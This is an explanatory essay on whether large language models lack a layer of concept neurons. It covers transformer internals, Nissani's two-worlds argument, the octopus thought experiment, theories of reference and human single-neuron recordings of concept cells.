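# Whether large language models lack a layer of concept neurons, and what the context-dependence of word meaning implies

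## How a language model turns words into numbers and predictions

A large language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Developers train it on text to predict how the text continues. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind. Their fluency has revived an old question about whether a system that works on the forms of words also represents what the words mean. Some critics doubt that it does. They say that the human brain has a layer of neurons that stands for concepts, while a language model has only words and statistics over words. A concept here is what different words, sentences or pictures have in common when they are about the same thing or property. For example, the English word "river", the German word "Fluss" and a photograph of the Danube share the concept of a river.

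Judging that claim requires knowing what parts a model has and what "neuron" and "layer" mean in that context. Almost all current language models are versions of the transformer, a design from 2017. This section follows the calculation from start to finish, using the unfinished sentence "She sat on the bank of the river and ..." as an example.

### Tokens and static embeddings

The first step cuts the text into tokens, the units that a language model reads and predicts. A token may be a whole word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Common words usually have their own tokens, so we can treat the nine words of the example as nine tokens. Each token has a number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. The vocabulary of gpt-oss-120b, the open model whose sizes are used below, has 201,088 entries, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The numbers don't encode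 meaning. Svozil (2026), in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, compares them to addresses because token 7193 is no closer in meaning to token 7194 than to token 20.

The address leads to a row in a table, the embedding matrix. Each row is a vector, a list of numbers (2,880 in gpt-oss-120b). The token's row is its static embedding, the fixed vector that the model looks up before it takes context into account. The word "the" occurs twice in the example and gets the same row both times. "Bank" gets the same row as it would in "The bank refused the loan". Training shapes these rows, so the row for "bank" can reflect what the word's many uses have in common, but it cannot show which use this one is. The rows also don't contain word order. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" use the same set of rows, so transformers supply information about position separately, by one of several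 methods.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer that has these vectors but no layers. It can only learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often comes after "Barack". At the end of the example, such a model would predict whatever is common after "and", regardless of the river, the bank and the woman, because it needs layers to do better than word-pair statistics.

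### The residual stream and attention

gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers, and each consists of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. At every token position the model keeps one vector, which starts out as the static embedding. Each block calculates a further vector and adds it to the one already there. With x for the vector at one position, a layer does this:

x′ = x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

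x″ = x′ + FeedForward(x′)

(The formulas leave out a rescaling step before each block.) The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, it equals the static embedding plus everything the blocks have added. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers exchange information through it. A block is said to "read" from the stream when it multiplies the vector by its weights, and to "write" to the stream when it adds its result. What a block writes stays in the stream unless a later block cancels it.

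Attention is the part that moves information between positions. An attention block contains a number of heads that work in parallel, 64 per layer in gpt-oss-120b. For a given position, a head first computes a score for that position and each position it can draw on. The score is an inner product: the head derives a vector from each of the two positions, multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. It then converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Finally it forms the weighted sum of the vectors at those positions, passes it through a matrix W and adds the outcome to the stream. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified:

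output at position i = Σ a(i, j) · x(j) · W, summed over all positions j up to and including i

Here a(i, j) is the weight that position j receives in the calculation for position i. For example, a head could put most of the weight at "river" on "bank", and the vector at "river" would then contain information from "bank".

The sum stops at position i because a model that learns to predict the next token must not have that token among its inputs, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The model enforces this by adding minus infinity to the score of every later position, which makes its weight zero. The vector at "bank" therefore depends only on "She sat on the bank". "Sat on" already favours the edge of a river over a financial institution, but the word "river" cannot contribute in any layer. The vectors at "river" and "and" can draw on both words. Someone looking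 for the settled sense of "bank" inside such a model may thus have to look at a later position than the word's own.

This restriction makes the vectors less useful than they could be, as a simple experiment shows. In *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) fed the input to the model twice in a row and took the vectors from the second copy, where every token has the complete text before it. Scores on a standard benchmark for vectors that represent texts rose by more than 9 per cent without further training. In *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*, Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026) tried repetition on tasks in which the model must label single words, for example as names of people or places. They fine-tuned seven models, and in all seven repetition gave a better average score than removing the restriction.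 As Kukić and colleagues suggest, some of that gain probably comes from the additional processing each word gets when the text is repeated, rather than from the extra context.

### The feed-forward block and its neurons

Whereas attention mixes positions, the feed-forward block works on each position alone. Ferrando and colleagues write it as

FeedForward(x) = g(x · W_in) · W_out

The matrix W_in turns the vector x into a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long. The function g, the non-linearity, then changes each number separately. The simplest choice of g, called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The matrix W_out turns the long list back into a vector of the stream's width, and the block adds this vector to the stream.

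A neuron, in a transformer, is one entry in the long list in the middle. It has one activation value at each token position. The same formula, written out neuron by neuron, becomes

FeedForward(x) = n₁ · out₁ + n₂ · out₂ + n₃ · out₃ + …, where nᵢ = g(x · inᵢ)

so each neuron i has two sets of weights. Its input weights inᵢ determine which vectors activate it, and its output weights outᵢ are the vector that it adds to the stream, in proportion to its activation nᵢ. Take a stream of only two numbers and a neuron with input weights (1, −1) and output weights (0, 3). If the stream holds (2, 1), the inner product is 2 − 1 = 1, the activation is 1, and the neuron adds (0, 3), which makes the stream (2, 4). If the stream holds (1, 2), the inner product is −1, ReLU turns it into 0, and the neuron adds nothing.

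*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed and tested the influential conjecture that the input weights pick out a pattern in the text so far and the output weights stand for the tokens likely to follow it. What a neuron writes may still differ from what it detects. For example, a neuron might respond to "Ireland" and write something closer to "Dublin" (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*). They measured, in 12 models, how far each neuron's output weights point in the same direction as its input weights. Neurons in the early and middle layers tended to write more of what they had detected, while those in the late layers tended to write its opposite and so remove it from the stream. Gerstner and Schütze classified the neurons from the weights alone, ignoring how often each is active on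 real text, but their result shows that a list of the texts that activate a neuron is not enough to determine what the neuron then does.

Many recent models have gated neurons, which have two sets of input weights instead of one. A gated neuron computes an inner product with each set, applies the non-linearity to one of the products, and multiplies the result by the other. Its activation can therefore be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, so the same neuron can add its output vector in some contexts and subtract it in others. Some recent models also split each feed-forward block into many smaller ones, called experts. gpt-oss-120b has 128 experts in every layer, and a small additional component selects four of them for each token. Most of the model's neurons are therefore not used for any given token.

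### Scores for the next token

After the last layer the model takes the vector at the final position, here at "and", and compares it with one more table. This table, the unembedding matrix, holds one vector u(w) for every token w in the vocabulary. The inner product of the final stream vector x with u(w) is the score of w, and a function called softmax turns all the scores into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(x · u(w)) / Σ exp(x · u(v)), where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary

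"Watched" might get a high probability and "mortgage" a low one. The system picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token.

Because the final vector is a sum, each token's score is also a sum, apart from the rescaling. Ferrando and colleagues use this to isolate a single neuron's contribution to the score, which is its activation times the inner product of its output weights with u(w). One can then list the tokens that a neuron makes more probable. This list may tie the neuron to a word by its output, even if quite different words activate it. The list covers only the neuron's direct effect on the scores. Later layers also take the neuron's output as input and may transform it.

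### Neurons and directions

So far "what a neuron responds to" has meant the value of one number. Information can also sit in a combination of numbers. Suppose that a feed-forward block had only two neurons and that they took these (invented) values at the last token of four texts:

| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sat on the bank of the river | 3 | 1 | 2 |
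| The boat drifted towards the bank | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| She opened an account at the bank | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| The bank refused the loan | 3 | 5 | −2 |

Neuron 1 has the value 3 for a text about a river and for a text about a loan. Neuron 2 has the value 3 for a text about a boat and for one about an account. Neither neuron alone separates water from money, but the value of neuron 1 minus the value of neuron 2 separates them without error. This difference is an example of a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons, or of the numbers in any other vector, treated as a single unit. Its weights are (1, −1). A single neuron is also a direction, with one weight equal to 1 and all the others 0, so neuron 1 is the direction (1, 0). The same neurons can take part in many directions at once, and researchers call this superposition when there are more directions than neurons.

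A network may therefore represent rivers even if no single neuron does. Whether individual numbers are likely to mean anything depends on where they are in the network. In the residual stream, they have no special standing. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream and adjust the weights of the surrounding blocks to match, and the model would behave exactly as before even though every number in the stream had changed. Only directions are worth examining there. Inside the feed-forward block, the non-linearity acts on each number separately, so a rotation would change the result. Neurons are therefore more likely than numbers in the stream to mean something on their own, though this is not guaranteed.

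### What the design leaves open

OpenAI divides the 116.83 billion parameters of gpt-oss-120b into three groups: 114.71 billion in the feed-forward blocks, 0.96 billion in attention, and 1.16 billion in the two tables that connect tokens with vectors. None of these parts is labeled "meaning". A critic who says that nobody built a concept layer into such a model is right about its design.

A model's architecture fixes the sizes of the matrices and the order of the operations, but the values in the matrices come from training, which adjusts them step by step to reduce prediction errors. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". They note that researchers who inspected recurrent networks, an older design for processing text, found single neurons that kept track of quotation marks and brackets, although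 the training had included no explicit instruction to do so. Finding out whether anything comparable happens with concepts requires examining trained models, because the architecture alone doesn't determine what they learn.

Researchers have two basic tools for such questions. The first is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. For example, researchers could record the vector at the last token of each of thousands of sentences containing the word "bank", label each sentence as being about water or money, and train a probe to tell them apart. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the vectors contain that information, but this does not show that the model uses it.

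In activation patching, an experimenter runs the model on one text, copies an activation from that run into a run on another text, and observes how the output changes. Ferrando and colleagues give an example in which copying the output of one feed-forward block changes the predicted word from "Italy" to "France".

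## The claim that language models have no concept neurons

Critics who deny that language models have concepts usually argue from how developers build and train the models, without examining a trained one. *Large Language Models Understanding* (Nissani, 2025) gives the clearest version of this argument. It describes what a speaker has to know, compares that with what a language model learns, and concludes that the model cannot understand its own output.

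### Nissani's model of language

In Nissani's description, a speaker's knowledge has four parts:

- K, a finite set of concepts, or more exactly of abstract representations of concepts in the speaker's brain
- W, a vocabulary with exactly as many words as K has concepts
- L, a map that leads from each concept to its word, and whose inverse leads from the word back to the concept
- P, the probability of each possible next word, given the text so far

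To speak, a person selects a concept in K, finds its word through L and says it. The listener applies the inverse of L and gets the same concept. Words and concepts match one to one because Nissani leaves out synonyms, homonyms (word forms with several unrelated meanings) and similar complications. The probabilities in P result from the meanings of the concepts, the relations between them and the rules of grammar. For example, "rain" often follows "heavy" in English partly because of what rain is like. Someone who lacks L hears only sounds, as people do with a language they don't know.

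Psycholinguists have long worked with a similar division. Willem Levelt and his colleagues developed a theory of speech production with separate strata for concepts, for words as grammatical units and for the sounds of words, in which activation spreads from the concepts to the words. Nissani cites recordings from human brain cells that respond to one person or thing across different kinds of stimuli, and he offers K as a simple model of the region where researchers found those cells.

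Humans learn K, W, L and P together. A language model's developers instead supply W as tokens and train the model to predict the next token, which amounts to learning P. Nissani infers that the model learns neither K nor L. He writes that a set of concepts is "evidently missing in any current LLM architecture".

### The ambiguity argument

Nissani supports this conclusion with a thought experiment about two worlds. It runs as follows:

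1. Two communities live in worlds so different that they have no concept in common. One might consist of humans and the other of intelligent ants. The humans have the concepts K and the ants have the concepts K′.
2. K and K′ could be the same size. A set of N concepts exists in the human world, and whatever exists is possible, so the ants could have N concepts too.
3. Every concept has exactly one word, so the two vocabularies are also the same size.
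4. By the same reasoning about possibility, the next-word probabilities of the two languages could be equal, or as close to equal as one likes.
5. The sound and spelling of a word are matters of convention, so the ants could use the same word forms as the humans.
6. A language model that trains on the human texts learns W and P but not K or L.
7. Since W and P are the same in both worlds, the model has no means of settling whether a word refers to a human concept or to an ant concept.

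Nissani concludes that the model's words are detached from concepts and therefore from meanings. Human speakers don't have this problem because they learned the concepts and the map of one particular world along with the words.

A language with three words shows how this works. Suppose that the words are "ba", "di" and "mo", and that the next word depends only on the one before it:

| Current word | Next is "ba" | Next is "di" | Next is "mo" |
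|---|---|---|---|
| ba | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| di | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| mo | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

In the human world, "ba" means cloud, "di" means rain and "mo" means puddle. In the ant world, the same words mean trail, food and nest. In both worlds, speakers say "di" after "ba" 70 per cent of the time. A learner who receives only a long string of these words can estimate all nine probabilities of one word following another by counting, but cannot tell from counting whether "ba" means cloud or trail, however long the string is.

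But suppose the learner knows that the text is about weather and how often people mention clouds, rain and puddles after one another. Only one of the six ways to pair the three words with the three concepts then fits the table. "Ba" must mean "cloud", for instance, because it is the only word that follows itself just 10 per cent of the time. P can therefore fix what each word means within a given world, but not which world the text is about.

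### Whether the ant world is possible

Nissani derives the possibility of the ant world from the principle that whatever exists is possible. Human next-word probabilities exist, so beings with human concepts can have them. It does not follow that beings with entirely different concepts could have the same probabilities. It is easy to invent a second world that fits when there are only three words. But for English, P covers every context in which a word can occur, including arithmetic, chess games, recipes and reports of physics experiments, and the ants' conversations would have to match P in all of them.

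Arithmetic is a particular problem for this argument. If an ant word behaves in every sum, count and comparison exactly as "seven" does, it is hard to see what else it could mean. The same applies to "and", "before" and "more". But if the ants have the concepts of seven and of more, K and K′ are no longer disjoint. The richer the language, the harder it is to keep P the same while changing every concept. Nissani could defend a weaker version in which the two worlds share abstract concepts but differ in, say, colours and tastes. That version would show only that some words are ambiguous.

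Even if the ant world is possible, that alone doesn't show that the model's words mean nothing. A human brain learns about its surroundings only through nerve impulses, and one can imagine a different world that produces the same impulses. Philosophers use such cases to ask what we can know, but they rarely conclude that human words refer to nothing. One common reason is that a word refers to what speakers have actually been in contact with, whatever else might have produced the same experience. The texts that a language model learns from also have an actual history, since people in this world wrote them. The two-worlds case shows that the model could not detect a different history by examining its texts, but it doesn't settle whether the actual history gives the model's words a reference, and philosophers disagree about that.

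### What a network learns from predicting words

The argument also depends on an inference from what developers train a model to predict to what it learns. A model cannot store P as a table. The vocabulary of gpt-oss-120b allows about 1.6 × 10²¹ four-token sequences, more than ten billion times its number of parameters. The model has to calculate the probabilities from something more compact.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, builds on this point. He argues that language models don't have enough memory to memorise their training data, so they have to guess missing words by some other method, and good guessing requires semantics. This doesn't quite follow, because some of the guessing could rely on grammar and common phrases. But he also identifies a premise that critics tend to leave unstated, which is that learning about word forms cannot produce semantics. Critics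 need this premise to get from "the training objective concerns only word forms" to "the model contains only knowledge of word forms". Søgaard notes that it is an empirical claim and may be false.

Adding a fourth word to the three-word language shows how a concept could emerge. Suppose that the new word, "zu", means the same as "ba", so it occurs in the same places and the same words follow it with the same probabilities. A network that represents "ba" and "zu" in the same way has less to learn, and it will predict well after "zu" even if that word is rare in the training text. The shared representation then represents what the two words have in common, although the training objective doesn't include concepts. This representation could still correspond either to clouds or to trails, so a network can have an internal representation of a concept and still be unable to determine which world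 that concept belongs to.

Nissani's simplified language has no synonyms, so this case cannot arise in it. If every word has exactly one concept, an internal state that stands for a word also corresponds to one concept, and a layer for words is indistinguishable from a layer for concepts. Nissani anticipates the objection that he has simplified too much. He accepts that surrounding words determine which meaning of a homonym applies, but says he would be very surprised if such irregularities were the basis of understanding. However, these irregularities are the cases that matter for the question of internal representation, because only they separate concepts from words.

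### A theorem about concepts in next-token predictors

In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) approach the same question mathematically. They assume that concepts generate text, as Nissani's speakers do, and ask what a network will contain if it learns only to predict that text.

Their definition of a concept is broad. A concept is a variable zᵢ with a fixed set of values, each of which is an attribute that people can interpret. Tense, for example, could have the values "past" and "present". Their other examples include topic, sentiment, plurality and grammatical role. All the concepts together form a list z = (z₁, z₂, …), and both the context x and the next token y depend on it:

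p(x, y) = Σ p(x | z) · p(y | z) · p(z), summed over all possible lists z

Dividing by p(x) gives

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | z) · p(z | x)

The context now enters only through p(z | x), the probabilities of the concepts given that context. A network that predicts the next token y perfectly must therefore capture whatever in those probabilities matters for predicting y, even though it is never given z.

The theorem specifies the form this information takes. Let f(x) be the vector that the model compares with the unembedding table to score the next token. Under three conditions,

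f(x) ≈ A · [log p(z₁ | x); log p(z₂ | x); …] + b

where A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. The square brackets contain one long column with the logarithm of the probability of every value of every concept. If tense were the only concept and the context "Yesterday she" made the past 90 per cent likely, f(x) would be log 0.9 (about −0.11) times one column of A, plus log 0.1 (about −2.30) times another, plus b. Each value of a concept thus has its own direction in the vector.

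How far the theorem applies to real models depends on whether they meet its conditions. One of these, the diversity condition, requires that if f(x) has m components, the unembedding table must contain m + 1 tokens whose vectors differ from one another in m independent ways. A model like gpt-oss-120b, which has far more tokens than vector components, should easily meet this condition.

Another condition is that the context leaves almost no doubt about the concepts, so that the remaining uncertainty, measured by the entropy H(z | x), approaches zero. This is implausible after two or three words but more plausible later in a text. *A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2023) argues that ambiguity falls as messages accumulate. If two messages arise independently from the same intention and have ambiguity levels ε₁ and ε₂, their combined ambiguity is ε₁ε₂. Four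 such messages with an ambiguity of 0.3 each would have a combined ambiguity of 0.0081. Consecutive sentences are not independent, and tense can change from one clause to the next, so this argument supports the condition mainly for stable properties such as topic.

The regularity condition is the hardest to accept. It requires p(z | y), the distribution over concepts given a single token, to be nearly the same for any two tokens. The distance between the two distributions must become small compared with 1/|log(1 − e^(−H))|, where H is the entropy above. This quantity is about 0.22 for H = 0.01 and shrinks to zero along with H. The condition applies even to "was" and "is", which differ sharply in what they indicate about tense. Liu and colleagues find the condition intuitive because a token usually has to do with only a few concepts, but they acknowledge that their assumptions are idealised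 and may not hold exactly for real data.

Liu and colleagues also tested the idea on five small models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. A second network learned, without labels, to split each model's vectors into components. For comparison, they trained a probe to detect the difference in each of 27 counterfactual pairs, which are texts that differ in a single concept. In the best version of the method, the unlabelled components correlated with the probes' estimates at about 0.70 to 0.80, versus about 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders, an established method that rewrites vectors as sums of a few learned directions. This is evidence that a linear calculation can recover information about such concepts from these models' vectors. As with any probe, the results don't show whether the models use that information. Concepts like tense are also much simpler than most of what Nissani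 puts in K.

The theorem gives a reason to think that a network which learns only P might still have K. It does not predict concept neurons, because A mixes the concepts across the whole vector, and there may be more concepts than the vector has components. It also does not solve the two-worlds problem. If the ants' texts had exactly the same probabilities and met the same conditions, the same vector would encode the ants' concepts just as well.

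### The octopus

Nissani's argument has a well-known predecessor. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

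Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks about B's experience with it. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it sends the kind of praise B used to send in reply to similar messages. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no idea what the request is about and cannot help.

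Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the purposes for which people use them. These intents concern something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. Text contains only one side of this relation, the expressions, so they conclude that a system cannot learn the relation from any amount of text. They compare this to training a model on Java programs without showing it their inputs and outputs, then asking it to run one.

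Bender and Koller's conclusion is compatible with a good deal of internal structure, since they accept that neural networks' representations capture aspects of meaning such as similarity between words. They regard these as a weak reflection of actual meaning. Their thesis covers only systems that learn just from predicting strings, and it exempts those that receive further information, such as how texts relate to each other or what a picture shows. When they gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a model from 2019, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current assistants give usable advice, but their developers also train them on human feedback and often on images, so this success does not directly refute the thesis.

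Other works put the same worry in terms of where meaning comes from. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) compares a model's sentence about apples with figures that ants happen to draw in the sand. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes the intuition behind the octopus story as the idea that the human reader supplies all the meaning. According to *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, models lack the right kind of intentions.

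### Relationality and adhesion

Two terms help to separate what the octopus has from what it lacks. Relationality is the set of relations between words or concepts, such as that oaks and pines are trees, that trees grow, and that people cut them down. Adhesion is a concept's connection to the world. Salt is connected mainly through its taste, and sodium chloride mainly through chemical theory and experiments. Abstract concepts have adhesion too. No one can see or taste charity, but the concept attaches to a pattern shared by many different stories, in which someone helps another person without expecting a reward.

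If each word in all English texts were replaced with a dot of its own colour, a model trained on the dots would have the same statistics as an ordinary language model, but its output would mean nothing to anyone until somebody turned the dots back into words. On this view, language models have relationality without adhesion (in Nissani's terms, P but not L), which is why they can write fluently without meaning anything.

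One objection is that the dots preserve more than relations within language. "The man rode the horse" is more common than "The horse rode the man" because people ride horses, not the other way around. The pattern of the dots therefore carries information about the world. The ambiguity argument is compatible with this, since another world might have a matching pattern, but the text is still more than an arrangement of marks.

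A bolder objection is that people could decipher such texts. Suppose that another civilisation received every English book, without pictures. Its scholars might recognise numbers from the page numbering, then arithmetic, then the formulas of physics. From these they could work out the words for "planet" and "year", and then "summer" and "winter". If so, the texts contain enough information to connect many words with the world. Sceptics reply that nobody has shown that this would work, and that the argument depends on a world much like ours, where scholars already know what a planet is. That reply has force because a language model begins training with random weights and has no concepts of its own to match with the words. The decipherment case does show that a learner who already has the right concepts can use structure to pick them out, as in the weather version of the three-word example.

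Most people who know about the Higgs boson have only read about it. Their knowledge goes back through articles and physicists to the experiments at CERN, and we still count their statements as being about the particle. A similar chain connects a language model's statements to those experiments. Unlike the model, however, human readers have direct contact with many other things, which they use to understand the articles. The comparison therefore shows that some words can acquire a reference through text, but not that an entire vocabulary could.

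### Whether reference is necessary, and what could supply it

Published replies to the octopus thought experiment disagree about whether language models lack reference at all. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) argues that a training corpus is not mere form, because people had already given its expressions meaning. It also points out that most people use "bacteria" and "nicotine" competently with only a vague idea of what counts as either. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) agrees that a model could not learn meaning from random marks but denies that human language is like that. It adds that people cannot access each other's private mental contents either, so reference in a shared language cannot depend on a private link between word and object.

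Other authors accept that reference is missing but deny that meaning requires it. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) objects that the octopus test assumes that reference determines meaning, when philosophers and cognitive scientists have found cases where it does not. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between reference, the thing an expression picks out, and sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. On this account, the representations in a language model could carry something like sense even if they refer to nothing.

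Søgaard goes further and argues that models have a form of reference. He distinguishes inferential semantics, the relations between pieces of text, from referential semantics, the relation between text and world. As evidence that models have the latter, he notes that researchers can map a language model's vectors onto vectors from other languages or from image models, sometimes without any examples of matching pairs. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) cites such mappings between words and images as an answer to the octopus thought experiment. If the octopus had a collection of photographs, it might match "coconut" to the right ones by comparing the overall arrangement of words with that of the pictures.

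In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised the general objection to arguments of this kind that a match in structure is too easy to find. Any three things, for example, can be paired with the words "ba", "di" and "mo". Søgaard answers that the distances between a model's vectors are fixed in advance, so a good match with an independent set of vectors is not trivial. This answer works against Newman but not against Nissani, because Nissani stipulates a second world that matches just as well. Søgaard claims only weak reference, his term for reference to some representation of the world, such as the vectors of an image model, rather than to the world itself.

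Some philosophers explain reference by connections outside the model. A man is called James because someone gave him the name and others picked it up, whether or not they can describe him. Similarly, a model might refer to things because its words come from people who referred to them. Søgaard considers this too permissive if nothing else is required, since a model that had learned only that capital letters follow full stops would also qualify. Others think only chatbots refer in this way, because chatbots learn from people's responses. Søgaard replies that if this further training happened to change no parameters, the models before and after it would be identical, yet only the second would count as understanding language. He thinks internal structure and outside connections both contribute.

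### Four readings of the claim

The statement that language models have no concept neurons, or no concept layer, can mean several different things:

| Reading | What it claims |
|---|---|
| Architectural | The design assigns no part of the model to concepts |
| Single-neuron | No neuron stands for one concept |
| Distributed | The model represents no concept anywhere, whether in a neuron, a direction or a larger pattern |
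| Referential | Nothing inside the model is about the world |

The distributed reading implies the single-neuron reading, but not the reverse, as the two-neuron example with "bank" showed.

The architectural reading is correct for the standard transformer, but the ambiguity argument doesn't establish it. Nissani infers from this fact about the design and from the training objective that models have not learned any concepts. That inference works only if we also assume that a network cannot learn what its developers have not specified.

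His argument doesn't support the single-neuron reading either, because it contains nothing about what individual neurons respond to. The evidence he cites for concepts in humans comes from recordings of single brain cells, so a fair comparison would need similar measurements in language models. The argument also doesn't support the distributed reading, because a network could represent concepts in detail and still face the choice between the human world and the ant world. Liu and colleagues' theorem gives a conditional reason to expect some such representation of concepts.

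The argument bears most directly on the referential reading, but supports it only partly. If two worlds could produce exactly the same text, a model that learns only from text cannot distinguish them. To conclude that the model's words are about neither world, one must also assume that reference depends only on what the model can distinguish. Those who trace reference to the people who wrote the training text reject that assumption.

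## Whether the human brain has a layer of concept cells

Nissani modelled K, his set of concepts, on the brain's concept cells, each of which responds to one person, place or thing across different pictures and names. The existence of these cells is well established, but it is less clear whether they form a layer that words must pass through to get their meaning. If they don't, critics have little reason to fault a language model for lacking such a layer.

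### From grandmother cells to concept cells

*How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* describes how two neuroscientists had similar ideas at almost the same time in the 1960s. Jerome Lettvin imagined a cell that responds to the sight of one's grandmother, and Jerzy Konorski proposed "gnostic" cells, or groups of cells, for categories of objects. "Grandmother cell" came to mean the extreme version of the idea, a cell that stands for one thing and nothing else. At the opposite extreme, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity across a huge number of cells, and every cell takes part in many patterns. According to *The Value of Failure in Science*, grandmother cells never caught on among neuroscientists, though popular science has regularly revived the idea.

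Testing these ideas requires recording from single cells in awake people, which doctors can do only when there is a medical reason. When drugs do not control a patient's epilepsy, surgeons may implant electrodes in the brain for about a week to find where the seizures start. Fine wires at the tips pick up spikes, the electrical pulses of nearby cells. The electrodes often end in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala. An early report, *Neural encoding of individual words and faces by the human hippocampus* (1988), described cells there that responded most to one of ten words in a memory task, and others that responded most to one face. Kreiman, Koch and Fried later reported, in *Category-specific visual responses of single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe*, that 14 per cent of 427 neurons responded selectively to categories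 such as animals, houses or famous people.

The best-known result comes from *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005), which studied eight patients. In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of people, animals, objects and buildings. The researchers identified the pictures that had made at least one cell respond. They later showed three to eight different versions of each of these pictures, presenting each version six times, for one second each time.

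The researchers recorded 993 units. A unit is a set of spikes that appears to come from one cell or, for about two thirds of these units, from a few cells whose spikes the researchers could not separate. Of the 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and those 132 responded on average to only 2.8 per cent of the pictures. To find out whether a unit responded to a particular person or thing rather than to one photograph, the researchers calculated how well its spike count separated all the pictures of that person or thing from all the others. A score of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. By this test, 51 units responded to a particular person, building, animal or object, with a median score of 0.94.

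One unit in the hippocampus responded to all seven photographs showing only the actress Jennifer Aniston and to almost none of the 80 other pictures. It was otherwise nearly silent. A unit in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, to photographs of her dressed as Catwoman and to the written words "Halle Berry", but not to other images of Catwoman. A third responded to pictures of the Sydney Opera House and of the Baha'i Temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the Opera House, so the response followed the patient's belief about what each picture showed.

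Few units responded to both pictures and names. Quian Quiroga and colleagues tested written names in 18 of their 21 sessions and found eight units that responded to pictures of a person or object and to the matching name but to no other name. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a later report, from 2009, of a neuron that responded to pictures of Saddam Hussein, to his written name and to a computer voice pronouncing it. In a recent study, *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, 314 units each responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of them also responded to the corresponding written name, which is the test that matters most for language. Only these 86 count as concept cells in that study.

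### How many cells respond to one concept

There are good reasons to think the Aniston unit is not a grandmother cell, although it looks like one. Quian Quiroga and colleagues showed the patient fewer than a hundred pictures, so the unit might have responded to other things the patient could recognise. It also responded to Lisa Kudrow, who starred with Aniston in the series *Friends*. They rejected the grandmother interpretation, partly because eight of their 51 units responded to two different people or things. They also argued that, if each cell responded to only one thing, they would have been very lucky to find that thing in half an hour.

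Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned this argument from luck into an estimate. They defined the sparseness a as the fraction of all the things a person can recognise to which a given cell responds. If a cell responds to s out of S pictures, and every value of a was equally likely beforehand, then the probability of each value afterwards is proportional to

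aˢ · (1 − a)^(S − s)

For a cell that responds to one picture in 100, this expression is highest at a = 1 per cent. Waydo and colleagues extended the calculation to groups of cells recorded together and applied it to 1,425 units from 11 patients. Their best estimate of a was 0.54 per cent, and they considered values between 0.2 and 1 per cent most likely.

The two medial temporal lobes together contain roughly a billion neurons, and about five million of them, or 0.5%, would respond to a typical picture. An adult recognises perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 objects, so at the same rate each cell would respond to 50 to 150 of them.

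A simpler calculation shows why the data do not fit grandmother cells. If only one cell in a billion responded to Jennifer Aniston, a session that records 42 units would have about one chance in 24 million of including it. If many cells responded to her, but each cell responded to only one of 10,000 things, a session with 42 units and 88 pictures would have on average 42 × 88 / 10,000, or about 0.4, responding units, whereas the recordings had an average of 7.9 per session.

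The estimate of cells per concept is more secure than the estimate of concepts per cell. As Waydo and colleagues point out, these cells might track what a person has recently seen or finds familiar. Each cell could then respond to only one or a few of the several hundred things the memory system is tracking at the time, though millions of cells would still respond to each thing. The true value of a could also be lower than 0.54 per cent, because the patients saw pictures of things they knew well and many cells stay silent throughout a recording. The model fits the data only approximately, since at that value it predicts 15.9 responding units per session, twice the number observed. This suggests that the cells differ in how selective they are.

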